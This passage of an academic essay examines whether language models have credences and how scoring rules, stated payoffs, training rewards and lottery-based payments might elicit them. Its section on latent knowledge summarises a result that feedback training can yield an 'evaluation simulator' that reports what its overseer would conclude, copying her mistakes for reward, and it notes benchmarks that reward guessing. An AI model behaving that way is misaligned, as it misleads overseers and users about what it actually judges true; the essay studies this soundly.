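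A model can play a role without replacing its underlying persona. Beckmann and Butlin report that Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) asked models to play historical figures and found that the models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. A model can talk like Charles Darwin without its activations representing Darwin's beliefs as true. If an experimenter tells a model to play a gambler who badly wants £1,000, the desire may belong to the gambler while the estimate of the chance of a crash belongs to the assistant persona. This is a problem for elicitation because bets and scoring rules assume that one agent has both the desire and the estimate.

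### Whether models have credences

Even if a language model had all the right preferences, payment could reveal its credence only if it had one. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about attributing credences to these models.

Their semantic claim is that researchers who describe a model as 75% confident generally mean it literally. These researchers can't just mean that a token has a probability of 0.75, because they attribute to models confidence in claims about the world, not only in predictions of the next word. They also want more than useful numbers, since they say they want honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

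Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models may plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated place through text commands and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the place would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. They conclude that if models have no credences, every attribution of one suffers presupposition failure. They count such attributions as false, and other philosophers would call them neither true nor false, but either way an experimenter would have no credence to recover.

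Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, current methods may not track them. A model's verbal report can vary from one sample to the next. Repeating the question 100 times and counting the answers removes some of this noise, but the count depends on the temperature and other sampling settings. Some settings discard all but the most likely tokens, which makes almost any model look certain. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match a credence.

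Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they are assigned to words rather than to propositions, as credences are. Suppose we ask a model whether it will rain, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.20 and "probably" 0.12, with the remaining 0.08 on irrelevant words. Its credence in rain would be 0.50 if we counted only "Yes", 0.60 if we added "yes", and 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 if we then divided by the total for yes and no. None of these figures uses the 0.12 on "probably", which also expresses some confidence in rain, and it is unclear how to combine that confidence with the word's probability. Rewording the question can also change all of these numbers.

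Bets are open to the same criticism as the three methods, even though they offer the model a choice and the three methods do not. A model expresses its choice between a bet and a lottery in tokens, so temperature, sampling and wording can distort that choice too. Economists often treat credences as numbers that summarise a person's consistent choices, which would make bets the right evidence. But Keeling and Street argue that people who attribute confidence to models mean a mental state that helps to explain behaviour.

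### Whose preferences

Unlike fifty choices made by one human subject, fifty answers from a language model might come from one agent or from fifty, depending on whether the preferences belong to the weights, an instance or a persona.

Few philosophers think that we are talking to the weights when we talk to a language model. David Chalmers rejects this view partly because the same weights behave so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits them. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may pass through servers in several cities and one chip may serve many conversations. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that let him describe its behaviour without claiming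 that it has a mind.

Chalmers's thread can continue through a change of model, as when a chatbot service passes a hard question to a more powerful model halfway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think the change brings in a new mind. As a model processes a conversation, it stores activations for each token and uses them later. In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and found a representation of "rabbit" active before Claude began the second line. A different model that took over partway through that line would receive the words so far but not the stored plan, and might end on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer instances to threads, and add two alternatives based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. On the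 model-persona view, a mind spans all the conversations in which one model adopts the same persona.

Suppose a model takes the bet on a crash over a lottery with a 30% chance, and on another occasion takes the lottery over the same bet. Whether anyone has been inconsistent depends on the view:

| Where the two answers come from | Weights | Instance | Instance-persona | Model-persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
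| One conversation, same persona | one agent | one agent | one agent | one agent |
| One conversation, persona changes in between | one agent | one agent | two agents | two agents |
| Two conversations, same persona | one agent | two agents | two agents | one agent |
| Two conversations, different personas | one agent | two agents | two agents | two agents |

If the answers in the table come from two agents, the agents disagree, which is no more irrational than two investors betting against each other. If the answers come from one agent, it has reversed a choice, and we need an explanation such as indifference, new information or incoherence.

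Each view has awkward consequences. An instance keeps its stored activations when its persona changes, so on the instance-persona view, the new persona is a new mind that starts with access to the previous one's beliefs and plans. On the model-persona view, one mind can hold contradictory beliefs, for example if a user in one conversation credibly reports that the market crashed this morning and a user in another credibly reports that it didn't. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the beliefs in both cases. The model-persona view also depends on personas having natural boundaries, and the evidence for that comes from a few studies, mostly of small open models. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin themselves call this evidence preliminary.

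The choice of view affects how to read experiments. Sun and colleagues asked a model about nine decision thresholds in separate prompts. If the answers switch between yes and no several times, they vary too much to yield a single threshold. But on the instance view, each answer came from a different instance, so the switches don't show that any instance had incoherent preferences. An experimenter interested in one instance could ask all nine questions in one conversation, but the model could then copy its earlier answers to look consistent. The experimenter could instead let the model reason about the case, then copy the conversation nine times and ask one question in each copy. The copies share a history and become separate instances only when their questions differ.

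### What representation theorems leave open

Leonard Savage proved that if a subject's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with exactly one credence function. Her utility function is also fixed, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The axioms require, for example, that if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, she prefers *A* to *C*, and that her ranking of two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. If a language model's choices satisfied the axioms, we could seemingly use the theorem to infer its credences from those choices.

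Savage's theorem takes preferences as given, though, so it can't establish whether a set of outputs expresses any. Suppose a huge table lists an answer for every pair of bets an experimenter might offer, and the answers satisfy all the axioms. By the theorem, some credence function fits the table. An interpretationist might accept that a system running on the table has simple preferences. Someone who requires internal representations would deny it, because the system contains only a list of answers and nothing that represents the chance of a crash. Both can accept the theorem, since they disagree about what a preference is.

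Savage's credence function is also unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. The investor had a credence of 0.2 in a crash and valued money twice as much after one, so she weighted the two states 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a ratio of 1 to 2. Someone with a credence of 1/3 in a crash who valued money equally in both states would weight them in the same ratio, and so would rank every bet for the £1,000 as she did. A subject's choices therefore can't show that she values the prize equally in both states, so we have to assume this before using the theorem to infer her credence.

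A model that violates the axioms may still have preferences, as people who violate them do. If some other preference would explain the violation, for example if the model's choices shift as they would for an agent who dislikes risk or who values money more after a crash, we have grounds for attributing that preference to the model and calling the assumption false. If the choices instead shift with the order of the options or the name of the currency, and no stable ranking of outcomes predicts the shifts, there is a stronger case for presupposition failure, meaning that the model has no preferences for the assumption to describe.

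## Whether a language model can be paid

A scoring rule gives a subject a reason to be honest only if she wants the score or the money it brings. Experimenters rarely worry about this with people, because most people want money and an experimenter who doubts it can offer more. With a language model, it is less obvious what paying would consist of. The word could refer to any of these:

- A stated payoff is a reward or loss that the prompt describes, such as £10 for a correct bet on rain.
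- A training reward is a score that a program uses to adjust the model's weights.
- A payment in the world is something like a donation that an experimenter makes when the model forecasts well.

A stated payoff can affect the model's answer because it is part of the text the model processes. A training reward affects later answers by changing the weights, even if no prompt mentions it. A donation changes neither the weights nor the text, so it can affect an answer only if the model has information about it.

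### Payoff tables as instructions

Economists who pay their subjects assume that the subjects would pursue the payoff without being told to. A language model might treat a stated payoff only as part of the task description, just as a student can work out how many loaves a baker should bake without wanting the baker's profits.

Sun and colleagues gave their models yes-or-no decisions like the baker's problem, instructing them in the prompt to choose the answer with the lower expected cost. They had built the tables of past cases themselves, so they knew what probability each table supported and which decision was best. They call the extra expected cost of a model's decision, compared with the best one, its regret, and split it into two parts. Belief loss is the extra expected cost of acting on the probability the model reported instead of the correct one. The rest, the optimization residual,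 arises when the model's decision differs from the one its reported probability implies.

For example, suppose the data support a 0.6 chance of hail, a needless warning loses 7 points and a missed hailstorm loses 3. The expected loss is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points for warning people and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points for staying silent, so staying silent is better by 1 point. Warning people would be better only if the chance of hail were above 0.7.

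| Reported chance of hail | Decision | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimization residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | warn | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | warn | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | stay silent | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the model's decision is better than its reported estimate implies, perhaps because it based the decision on a different estimate.

On the easiest tables, GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning had no regret at any threshold, and neither did Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with more reasoning. On harder tables, these models incurred regret, mainly because their probabilities were wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large optimization residuals even on the easy tables. The best models can therefore act on a stated payoff almost perfectly when the probability is easy to find. But the prompt included an instruction to minimise expected cost, so a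 model with no interest in the points could have done just as well.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose that tests of factual knowledge should state their payoffs too. Most popular benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know. In what they call an open-rubric evaluation, the prompt includes the scoring system. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points, then answering with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

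*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 3 makes it worth answering only above 75%, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. A model that answers a question at the first penalty and abstains at the second would, if it followed the rubric correctly, have a credence between 0.75 and 0.9 in its answer.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, so the stated payoffs influenced them. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining every time. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. The models may instead have estimated their chances well but applied the rubric badly. An experimenter could check this by also asking for probabilities, as Sun and colleagues did.

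An open rubric also works partly as an instruction. One of the sample wordings tells the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. This rule follows from the payoffs, but a model could follow it even if no points were mentioned. That is fine for Kalai and colleagues, who want a fair test of whether a model can adjust its guessing to the stakes, but it is a problem for an experimenter who hopes that the points themselves will make the model honest.

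### Betting with imaginary coins

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) compared forecasts with and without a stated payoff. Six models had answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three other models predicted which answers were correct. In the control condition, the forecasting models only said yes or no. In the payoff condition, they started with 1,000,000 units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Each forecasting model went through the questions three times in each condition, in four rounds with feedback after each.

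The models were right in 81.5% of predictions when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a study (p = 0.089). Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last with betting, and by 2.9 without it. Part of this gap arose because the betting runs started 4.1 points less accurate, though they finished 4.9 points more accurate.

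Even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the coins, because the prompts differed in other ways. The control prompt described the model as a careful forecaster, while the betting prompt described it as an expert gambler who hoped to earn a lot of LLMCoin, and told it to maximise its balance. The betting prompt also required a stake for each prediction, which may have led the model to consider how likely each answer was. Todasco acknowledges that little in the prompts suggested that the coins mattered.

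The size of the bets was more informative. Bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, and bets of 40,000 or more were right 99% of the time. Todasco concludes that betting makes a model's confidence visible. That seems right, but the control condition never asked models for their confidence as a percentage, so we can't tell whether the bets were more informative than a direct answer would have been.

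The payoffs also don't explain why the stakes varied as they did. At even odds, a bet of *s* coins on a prediction with credence *p* has an expected profit of *s*(2*p* − 1). In the last round, a bettor who wanted only the highest expected balance would therefore bet the maximum on its surest predictions until it ran out of coins. The nine betting runs began that round with about 38 million coins together, enough for about 380 maximum bets, but the models placed only 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more over all four rounds. They might have been avoiding risk, or they might have been reproducing the way people write about sensible gambling, with larger bets on surer things. If the latter, the coins gave the models a scale for expressing confidence but no incentive.

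### Whether a better prize produces better work

An experimenter can test whether a prize influences a model by changing only the prize and keeping the instructions the same. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people of one nationality or another, saving animals of different species, or adopting one of two policies. They used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so each model's choices fitted a stable ranking.

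Next, each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models then compared the two texts without being told which outcome was attached to each.

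Excluding ties, the judges preferred the text written for the better prize in 51.2% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the better prize may have had a small effect or none. In another comparison, both prompts offered the same prize, but one added an appeal stressing that the competition was important and that the model needed to do well. The text written after the appeal won 76.8% of the time. Text written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time.

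Texts written for the better prize won 48.6% of the time against texts written with the ordinary prompt, while texts written after an appeal to effort easily beat them. The missing effect is therefore unlikely to mean that the models were already doing their best for the worse prize. Similarity in the prizes' value doesn't seem to explain it either, since larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger effects. Letting the models reason before writing essays also made no difference.

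The models did write worse texts when winning would fund a harmful cause than when the prompt named no cause, and won only 40.5% of comparisons. This looks like what an agent would do if it didn't want the harmful outcome. But training had probably taught the models to avoid the causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, so the mere mention of one may lower the quality of the writing.

Experimenters pay people in belief elicitation for two reasons. The first is to get them to think about a hard question instead of giving a convenient number. If a model doesn't write a better essay for a prize it ranks highly, there is little reason to expect it to think harder about a probability for £10, and asking it to think hard would probably work better. The second reason is to make an honest report more attractive than a dishonest one. This requires the model to make a choice but no extra effort, and the models'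 rankings were very consistent when they made choices.

A model's consistent choices may not express a desire for the outcomes it chooses. A flower show judge can rank the entries consistently without caring who wins. Zhou and Ackerman similarly distinguish a model's evaluation of outcomes from its motivation to bring them about. They add that newer models, or models in other settings, might show motivation that their experiment didn't find.

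If a model answered better after being offered a $200 tip, it might be responding to the money or to the implication that the answer matters. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which emotional appeals or statements about a task's importance improved models' answers, and work on prompts that offer a tip for a correct answer. An experimenter could compare a tip for a correct answer with the same tip for any answer. The money would give the model a reason to improve only in the first case, while the implied importance could improve its answers in both.

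### Scores as training rewards

Scores can shape a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't value them. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use benchmark results to choose among training data, algorithms and finished models. If the benchmarks reward guessing, developers will tend to release models that guess.

Reinforcement learning applies this kind of selection directly to the model's outputs. In a typical method, the model generates several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This process gives the model nothing and works the same whether or not the model wants a high score.

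This changes what it means for a scoring rule to be proper. With a human subject, the proof compares the value to her of different reports. In training, it compares the average rewards of different outputs, and so identifies the output that training should make more common. The assumption that the subject values each point equally becomes a requirement that the program maximise the average score. Suppose a model reports the chance of an event that happens 70% of the time. If the reward is the quadratic score, the best report is 0.7. If the reward is the square root of that score, the best report is about 0.65, much as it would be for a risk-averse forecaster. The model's distortion comes from the developer's formula, which we can read, whereas we would have to infer the forecaster's utility function.

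Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a proper scoring rule in this way. Developers usually train models on questions with known answers by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing and gives the model no reward for stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues had the model state both an answer and a confidence *q* that it was correct. They then subtracted a squared penalty from the usual point, so that the reward was

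1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one.

If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)². For any answer, the best confidence is *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Both terms are necessary because, with the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier training methods, which rewarded only calibration, had this weakness. A logarithmic penalty can't replace the squared one, because its penalty for uncertainty can outweigh the point for a correct answer. The table shows the expected reward under each scheme when the stated confidence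 equals the true probability.

| Chance the answer is correct | Squared penalty alone | Correctness and squared penalty | Correctness and logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Although the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, if a model's best answer had a 50% chance of being correct, the logarithmic scheme would reward the model more for giving an answer that was certain to be wrong.

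Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some questions to make the answers uncertain. They measured calibration by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Training on correctness alone left an average gap of 0.37. Adding the squared penalty reduced the gap to 0.03 and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%.

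The improvement came mainly from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 0.34. On six other sets of questions, the gap for the model trained with the new reward was 0.21, which was smaller than the 0.46 for ordinary training but still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the new reward sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, so its confidences added up to more than 1. The proof concerns the output with the highest average reward, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find that output or that the model will respond in the same way to new questions.

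Good calibration also doesn't show that the model is reporting a belief it already had. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions about obscure rivers correctly. Training with the squared penalty would favour a confidence of 0.7 on all of them, unless the model could tell which ones it was more likely to get right. The model could learn to give that figure even if it had no degree of belief before training. Paying a human forecaster is different, because the payment gives her a reason to report a credence she already has.

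Sun and colleagues found some evidence that training can improve a model's reports without improving whatever guides its decisions. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on tables, clinical notes and descriptions of the weather. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities the model reported, but its decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in separate conversations. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but barely improved the reported probabilities. If a single estimate guided both, we would expect improving one to improve the other.

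### When good feedback isn't enough

To apply a scoring rule, someone has to establish whether the event happened. This is easy for a forecast of rain tomorrow, but a developer might also want a model to be honest about things that people can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether training on feedback can produce this kind of honesty.

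Training a language model differs from the usual way of designing incentives. An auctioneer who wants to know how much a bidder values a painting takes the bidder's preferences as fixed, and has to hand over the painting to the winner. A developer uses rewards to shape the model's goals, and hopes that the model will remain honest when it answers users' questions without being rewarded.

Suppose a developer trains a model to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer checks each answer and rewards the model for agreeing with her. The model could learn to say what it considers most likely, which Friedl and colleagues define as honesty, or to say what the engineer would conclude. They call the second type of model an evaluation simulator. If the engineer is always right and the model can find the right answer, both policies produce the same answers and get the same rewards. Their answers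 and rewards differ when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, then any model that performs optimally under all conditions will be an evaluation simulator, because agreeing with her mistakes earns more reward. If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an evaluation simulator or the honest policy. The second result assumes that training doesn't favour any of the models that perform optimally in the training situations, so it doesn't show that feedback always fails. A developer might avoid the problem by using evidence from inside the network, or training might happen to favour the honest policy for some other reason.

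The theorems cover best guesses, not reported probabilities, but the ambiguity seems to apply to both. A model could learn to report its credence that the code is correct or its credence that the engineer will call it correct. If the engineer were always right in training, the same number would be optimal under a strictly proper score in both cases. Changing the scoring formula wouldn't help, because the two policies differ in which event the number describes.

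### Payments outside the conversation

Suppose an experimenter promises to give £10 to a malaria charity for each accurate forecast. Identical prompts give a model the same token probabilities whether or not she later pays. Keeping her promises can therefore affect a model's answers only by producing evidence that she is likely to pay, such as a receipt in the context window or reports of earlier donations in the training data. Human subjects also answer before they are paid, but they may have dealt with the laboratory before, and they can complain if the money doesn't arrive.

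It is also unclear who would receive the payment. A person can spend her winnings after the experiment, but an instance of a model may produce nothing more after its forecast. If the preferences belong to the instance, the payment has to serve something it cares about beyond the conversation, so a donation is a more plausible prize than cash. If they belong to a persona that appears in many conversations, the payment might benefit a later conversation, but the system making the forecast still has to care about that benefit.

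Donating real money to a charity wouldn't by itself show that the model valued the donation. It would be better evidence if a promised donation changed the model's behaviour without any instruction to earn it, and changed it more when the model ranked the charity higher. The effect should also disappear if the experimenter told the model that the charity would receive the money whatever the model did. The experimenter could then make the preferred donation compete with something else the model usually pursues, such as finishing a task quickly. Giving up some of that other goal to secure the donation would be stronger evidence than choosing the charity's name from a list.

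The sponsor in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment offered prizes of roughly this kind, and the models didn't write better texts for the outcomes they ranked higher. Someone who thinks models have preferences could reply that the models didn't believe an essay competition would save 1,000 people from a terminal illness. The weaker texts for harmful causes count somewhat against this reply, since a model that dismissed the story would have no reason to write worse texts. But the mention of harm might have been enough to weaken the texts, even if the models didn't believe the story. Real donations with credible records could help settle the matter.

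Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Such advice is weak evidence that a model wants a charity to receive money, since a model can recommend a charity because it judges that charity to be the best answer to the user's question.

### Whether following instructions is enough

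Elicitation arguably doesn't require the model to want anything. A broker who has agreed to maximise a client's profits reveals her estimates through her trades, even if she doesn't care whether the client gets rich. Likewise, if we tell a model to maximise its expected quadratic score and it does so using its own estimate of the probability of rain, it will report that estimate, by the same algebra that applies to a forecaster who wants the money. We then need to assume only that the model pursues the payoff we describe, which we can test without deciding whether it has desires.

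This reply works well for some purposes. A doctor who uses a model to decide which patients should have more tests only needs it to apply her payoffs, whether or not it values them. A payoff table can also be clearer than a request for honesty. For example, the model can use it to work out whether to guess when it is 60% sure.

But models don't always adopt the payoffs they are given. Yamin and colleagues (2026), cited by Sun and colleagues, inferred models' preferences from their reported probabilities and decisions, and found that the models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of following the user's. An experimenter who assumed that such a model had followed the payoff table would infer the wrong credence from its choices. If the departures were regular enough to reveal another set of preferences, she might correct for them, as she could with the investor who values money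 more after a crash.

We pay a human forecaster so that she has a reason to tell the truth even if she would rather please her audience, and if £10 isn't enough, we can offer £1,000. If a model only follows instructions, raising the stated prize gives it no additional reason to be honest. A model that obeys an instruction to maximise its score would probably also give its honest probability if we simply asked for it, and a model that disregards that request may disregard the payoff table too. The table can make the task more precise, but when we suspect that the model won't answer honestly, it doesn't give us the independent reason to trust the answer that payment gives us with people.

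An instruction to pursue a payoff also has to specify how to treat risk. Sun and colleagues did this by telling their models to minimise expected cost. Todasco told his to maximise their final balance, but a model can't know in advance which bets will do that, so it has to decide how much of a likely gain to give up to reduce the chance of a large loss.

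## Attitudes to risk and payment in lottery chances

An experimenter can instruct a language model to maximise its expected score, but people paid by score bring their own attitudes to risk. Under the quadratic rule, risk-averse people report probabilities closer to 0.5 than their actual beliefs. The usual remedy is to pay them in chances of winning a fixed prize. This relies on people reducing compound lotteries to a single chance of winning, which many don't do.

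### How curved utility bends a report

Suppose the forecaster's utility for a payment is its square root. Her first pound is then worth 1 to her, but going from £9 to £10 is worth only 0.16. The station pays her by the quadratic rule, and her credence in rain is 0.7. If we count the top payment as 1, her options look like this:

| Her report | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility |
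|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| 0.65 | 0.937 | 0.760 | 0.884 |
| 0.7 | 0.954 | 0.714 | 0.882 |
| 0.8 | 0.980 | 0.600 | 0.866 |

Honesty still earns her the most money on average, but a report of about 0.65 gives her the highest expected utility. Lowering her report from 0.7 to 0.65 costs her a little on a rainy day, when she is well paid anyway, and gains her more on a dry day, when extra money means more to her. Setting the slope of her expected utility to zero shows that her best report satisfies

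*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × √(dry-day score / rainy-day score).

When *r* is above 0.5, the dry-day score is the lower of the two, so the square root is less than 1 and the report is lower than the credence. Credences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 lead to reports of about 0.74, 0.83 and 0.96. A credence of 0.5 leads to an honest report, because the two scores are then equal.

A taste for risk has the opposite effect. If her utility were the square of the payment, she would report 0.8 when her credence was 0.6, and 1 when it was two thirds or more. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, credits Winkler and Murphy with describing both effects in 1970.

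An experimenter who knew the forecaster's utility function could correct for the distortion. Under square-root utility, a report of 0.7 implies a credence of about 0.76. Alternatively, the experimenter could adjust the payments in advance, as Winkler suggested in 1969. If the station paid the square of the quadratic score, her utility would be the quadratic score itself, and reporting her true credence would again be her best option.

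Savage, like de Finetti, suggested keeping the sums small. If the forecaster has £100 and values each outcome by the square root of her total money, including the payment, a top prize of £10 barely distorts her report, which is 0.696. But if she takes the square root of the payment alone, as in the table, smaller payments don't help, because dividing every payment by ten leaves her best report unchanged.

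Knowing her utility function may not be enough either. Rank-dependent theories of choice hold that people also distort probabilities, typically giving too much weight to small chances and too little to moderate and large ones. One common formula gives a chance *p* of the better outcome a weight of

*W*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where a smaller γ means more distortion. With γ at 0.6, a chance of 0.7 gets a weight of only 0.53. Carvalho proves that if the experimenter tailors the scoring rule to such a person's utility function, she will report the weight instead of her credence. The forecaster would report 0.53, and seem to have almost no opinion about the rain.

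### Risk aversion read from logits

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked for attitudes to risk in twelve language models. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of two investment portfolios and asked the model to choose one by outputting a single letter.

Economists often assume that people choose the option with the highest sum of utility and random noise. For one standard kind of noise, the chance of each choice follows the same formula that turns a model's logits into token probabilities, with temperature corresponding to the amount of noise. Buchanan and Foster therefore treated the logit for each letter as the model's utility for the portfolio that letter labeled. They read the logits of seven open models directly. For five commercial models, whose logits they couldn't see,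 they estimated them from repeated choices.

They then fitted a utility of

μ − β(σ² + μ²)

to each model's choices, where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive β means that the model is risk averse. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3. For example, suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 10% and 30%. The formula favours the riskier portfolio if β is below about 0.0046, so Qwen 3 should prefer the riskier one and Ministral 3 the safer one.

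Like textbook investors, the models consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects, and they rarely preferred *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* but *C* to *A*. But when both answer letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put an average of over 95% of the probability on one letter. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two also changed the odds between them. The effect was largest for Google's Gemma 4, whose average score on this test corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

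Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice with the portfolios swapped and averaged the results, so a constant preference for one position doesn't explain the risk aversion they found. They also point out that such a preference changes the choice only when the options are nearly equal, which makes it fairly harmless to an investor. In belief elicitation it is more serious, because the experimenter is looking for the chance at which the subject finds a bet and a lottery equally good. Suppose the logit for a bet on rain exceeds the logit for a lottery with chance *m* by

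*k*(*p* − *m*) + *a*,

where *a* is a bonus for the option listed first. With the bet listed first, the model switches to the lottery at *m* = *p* + *a*/*k*. If *p* is 0.7, *k* is 10 and *a* is 1, the model seems to have a credence of 0.8 when the bet comes first and 0.6 when the lottery does. Averaging the two orders gives 0.7, but only if the bonus is the same size in both.

The meaning of "risk aversion" is less clear here. The formula for noisy choice matches the formula for token probabilities, but this match is purely mathematical and would hold even for a model that picked letters at random, so it isn't evidence that logits are utilities. Better evidence is that β predicts the choices fairly well. Even so, a language model doesn't have to live on the returns from the portfolio it chooses, as a person does. The models may favour caution because most writing about savings recommends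 it. A positive β would then describe the advice they give, not how they value gains and losses of their own.

An interpretationist could reply that if risk aversion predicts a model's choices, then the model is risk averse. But the same attitude may not affect its reports under a scoring rule. A model could recommend safe portfolios yet report a belief of 0.7 under the quadratic rule without moving it towards 0.5. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the attitudes they measured extend beyond portfolios, or persist when a model reasons before it answers.

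They also trained Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a β of either 0.0001 or 0.0045. On new portfolios, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. Given the standard errors they report, these differences from the targets are too large to be chance, but they are small in practical terms. The training also nearly eliminated the model's preference for one letter when the portfolios were identical. An experimenter can only measure a person's attitude to risk and correct for it, but she may be able to set an open model's. However, training on portfolios might not change how the model treats points in a scoring rule.

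### The binarized scoring rule

When the forecaster can win only £10 or nothing, the curve of her utility between those amounts can't bend her report. Healy traces the idea of paying in chances back to work by Savage and by C. Smith in the 1950s and 1960s. The version that most experimenters now use comes from Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. For a forecast of rain, it works like this:

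1. The forecaster reports a chance of rain, say 0.7.
2. The weather determines her error, which is the squared distance between her report and what happened. It is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely.
4. She wins £10 if the number drawn is higher than her error, and nothing otherwise.

These steps produce the 91% and 51% chances described earlier, or 79% overall at a credence of 0.7. Reporting 0.65, which suited her under square-root utility, would lower her overall chance to 78.75%, so she no longer has a reason to report less than her credence.

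Experimenters can also explain the rule without squaring anything. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, describe an equivalent version in which the computer draws two numbers. If it rains, the forecaster wins when her report is above the smaller number, and if it stays dry, she wins when her report is below the larger one. If she reports 0.7 and it rains, she loses only when both numbers are above 0.7, which has a chance of 0.3² = 0.09, so she again has a 91% chance of winning.

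The binarized rule can also work for someone who doesn't follow expected utility theory. A person who distorts probabilities might treat a 79% chance as if it were 60%, but she would treat a 78.75% chance as slightly less than 60%, so reporting honestly would still be her best choice. This works only if she calculates the overall chance before distorting it.

Hossain and Okui tested the rule on questions with known probabilities and found that subjects' reports were closer to the truth than under the quadratic rule. Each of their subjects used both rules, but Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same advantage when each subject used only one.

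### Matching probabilities with a random draw

The economists David Grether (1981) and Edi Karni (2009) proposed versions of a mechanism that also pays in chances of one prize, but asks directly for the subject's matching probability. It resembles the sale of a bet at a random price, with a lottery in place of the money:

1. The forecaster reports a number *r*.
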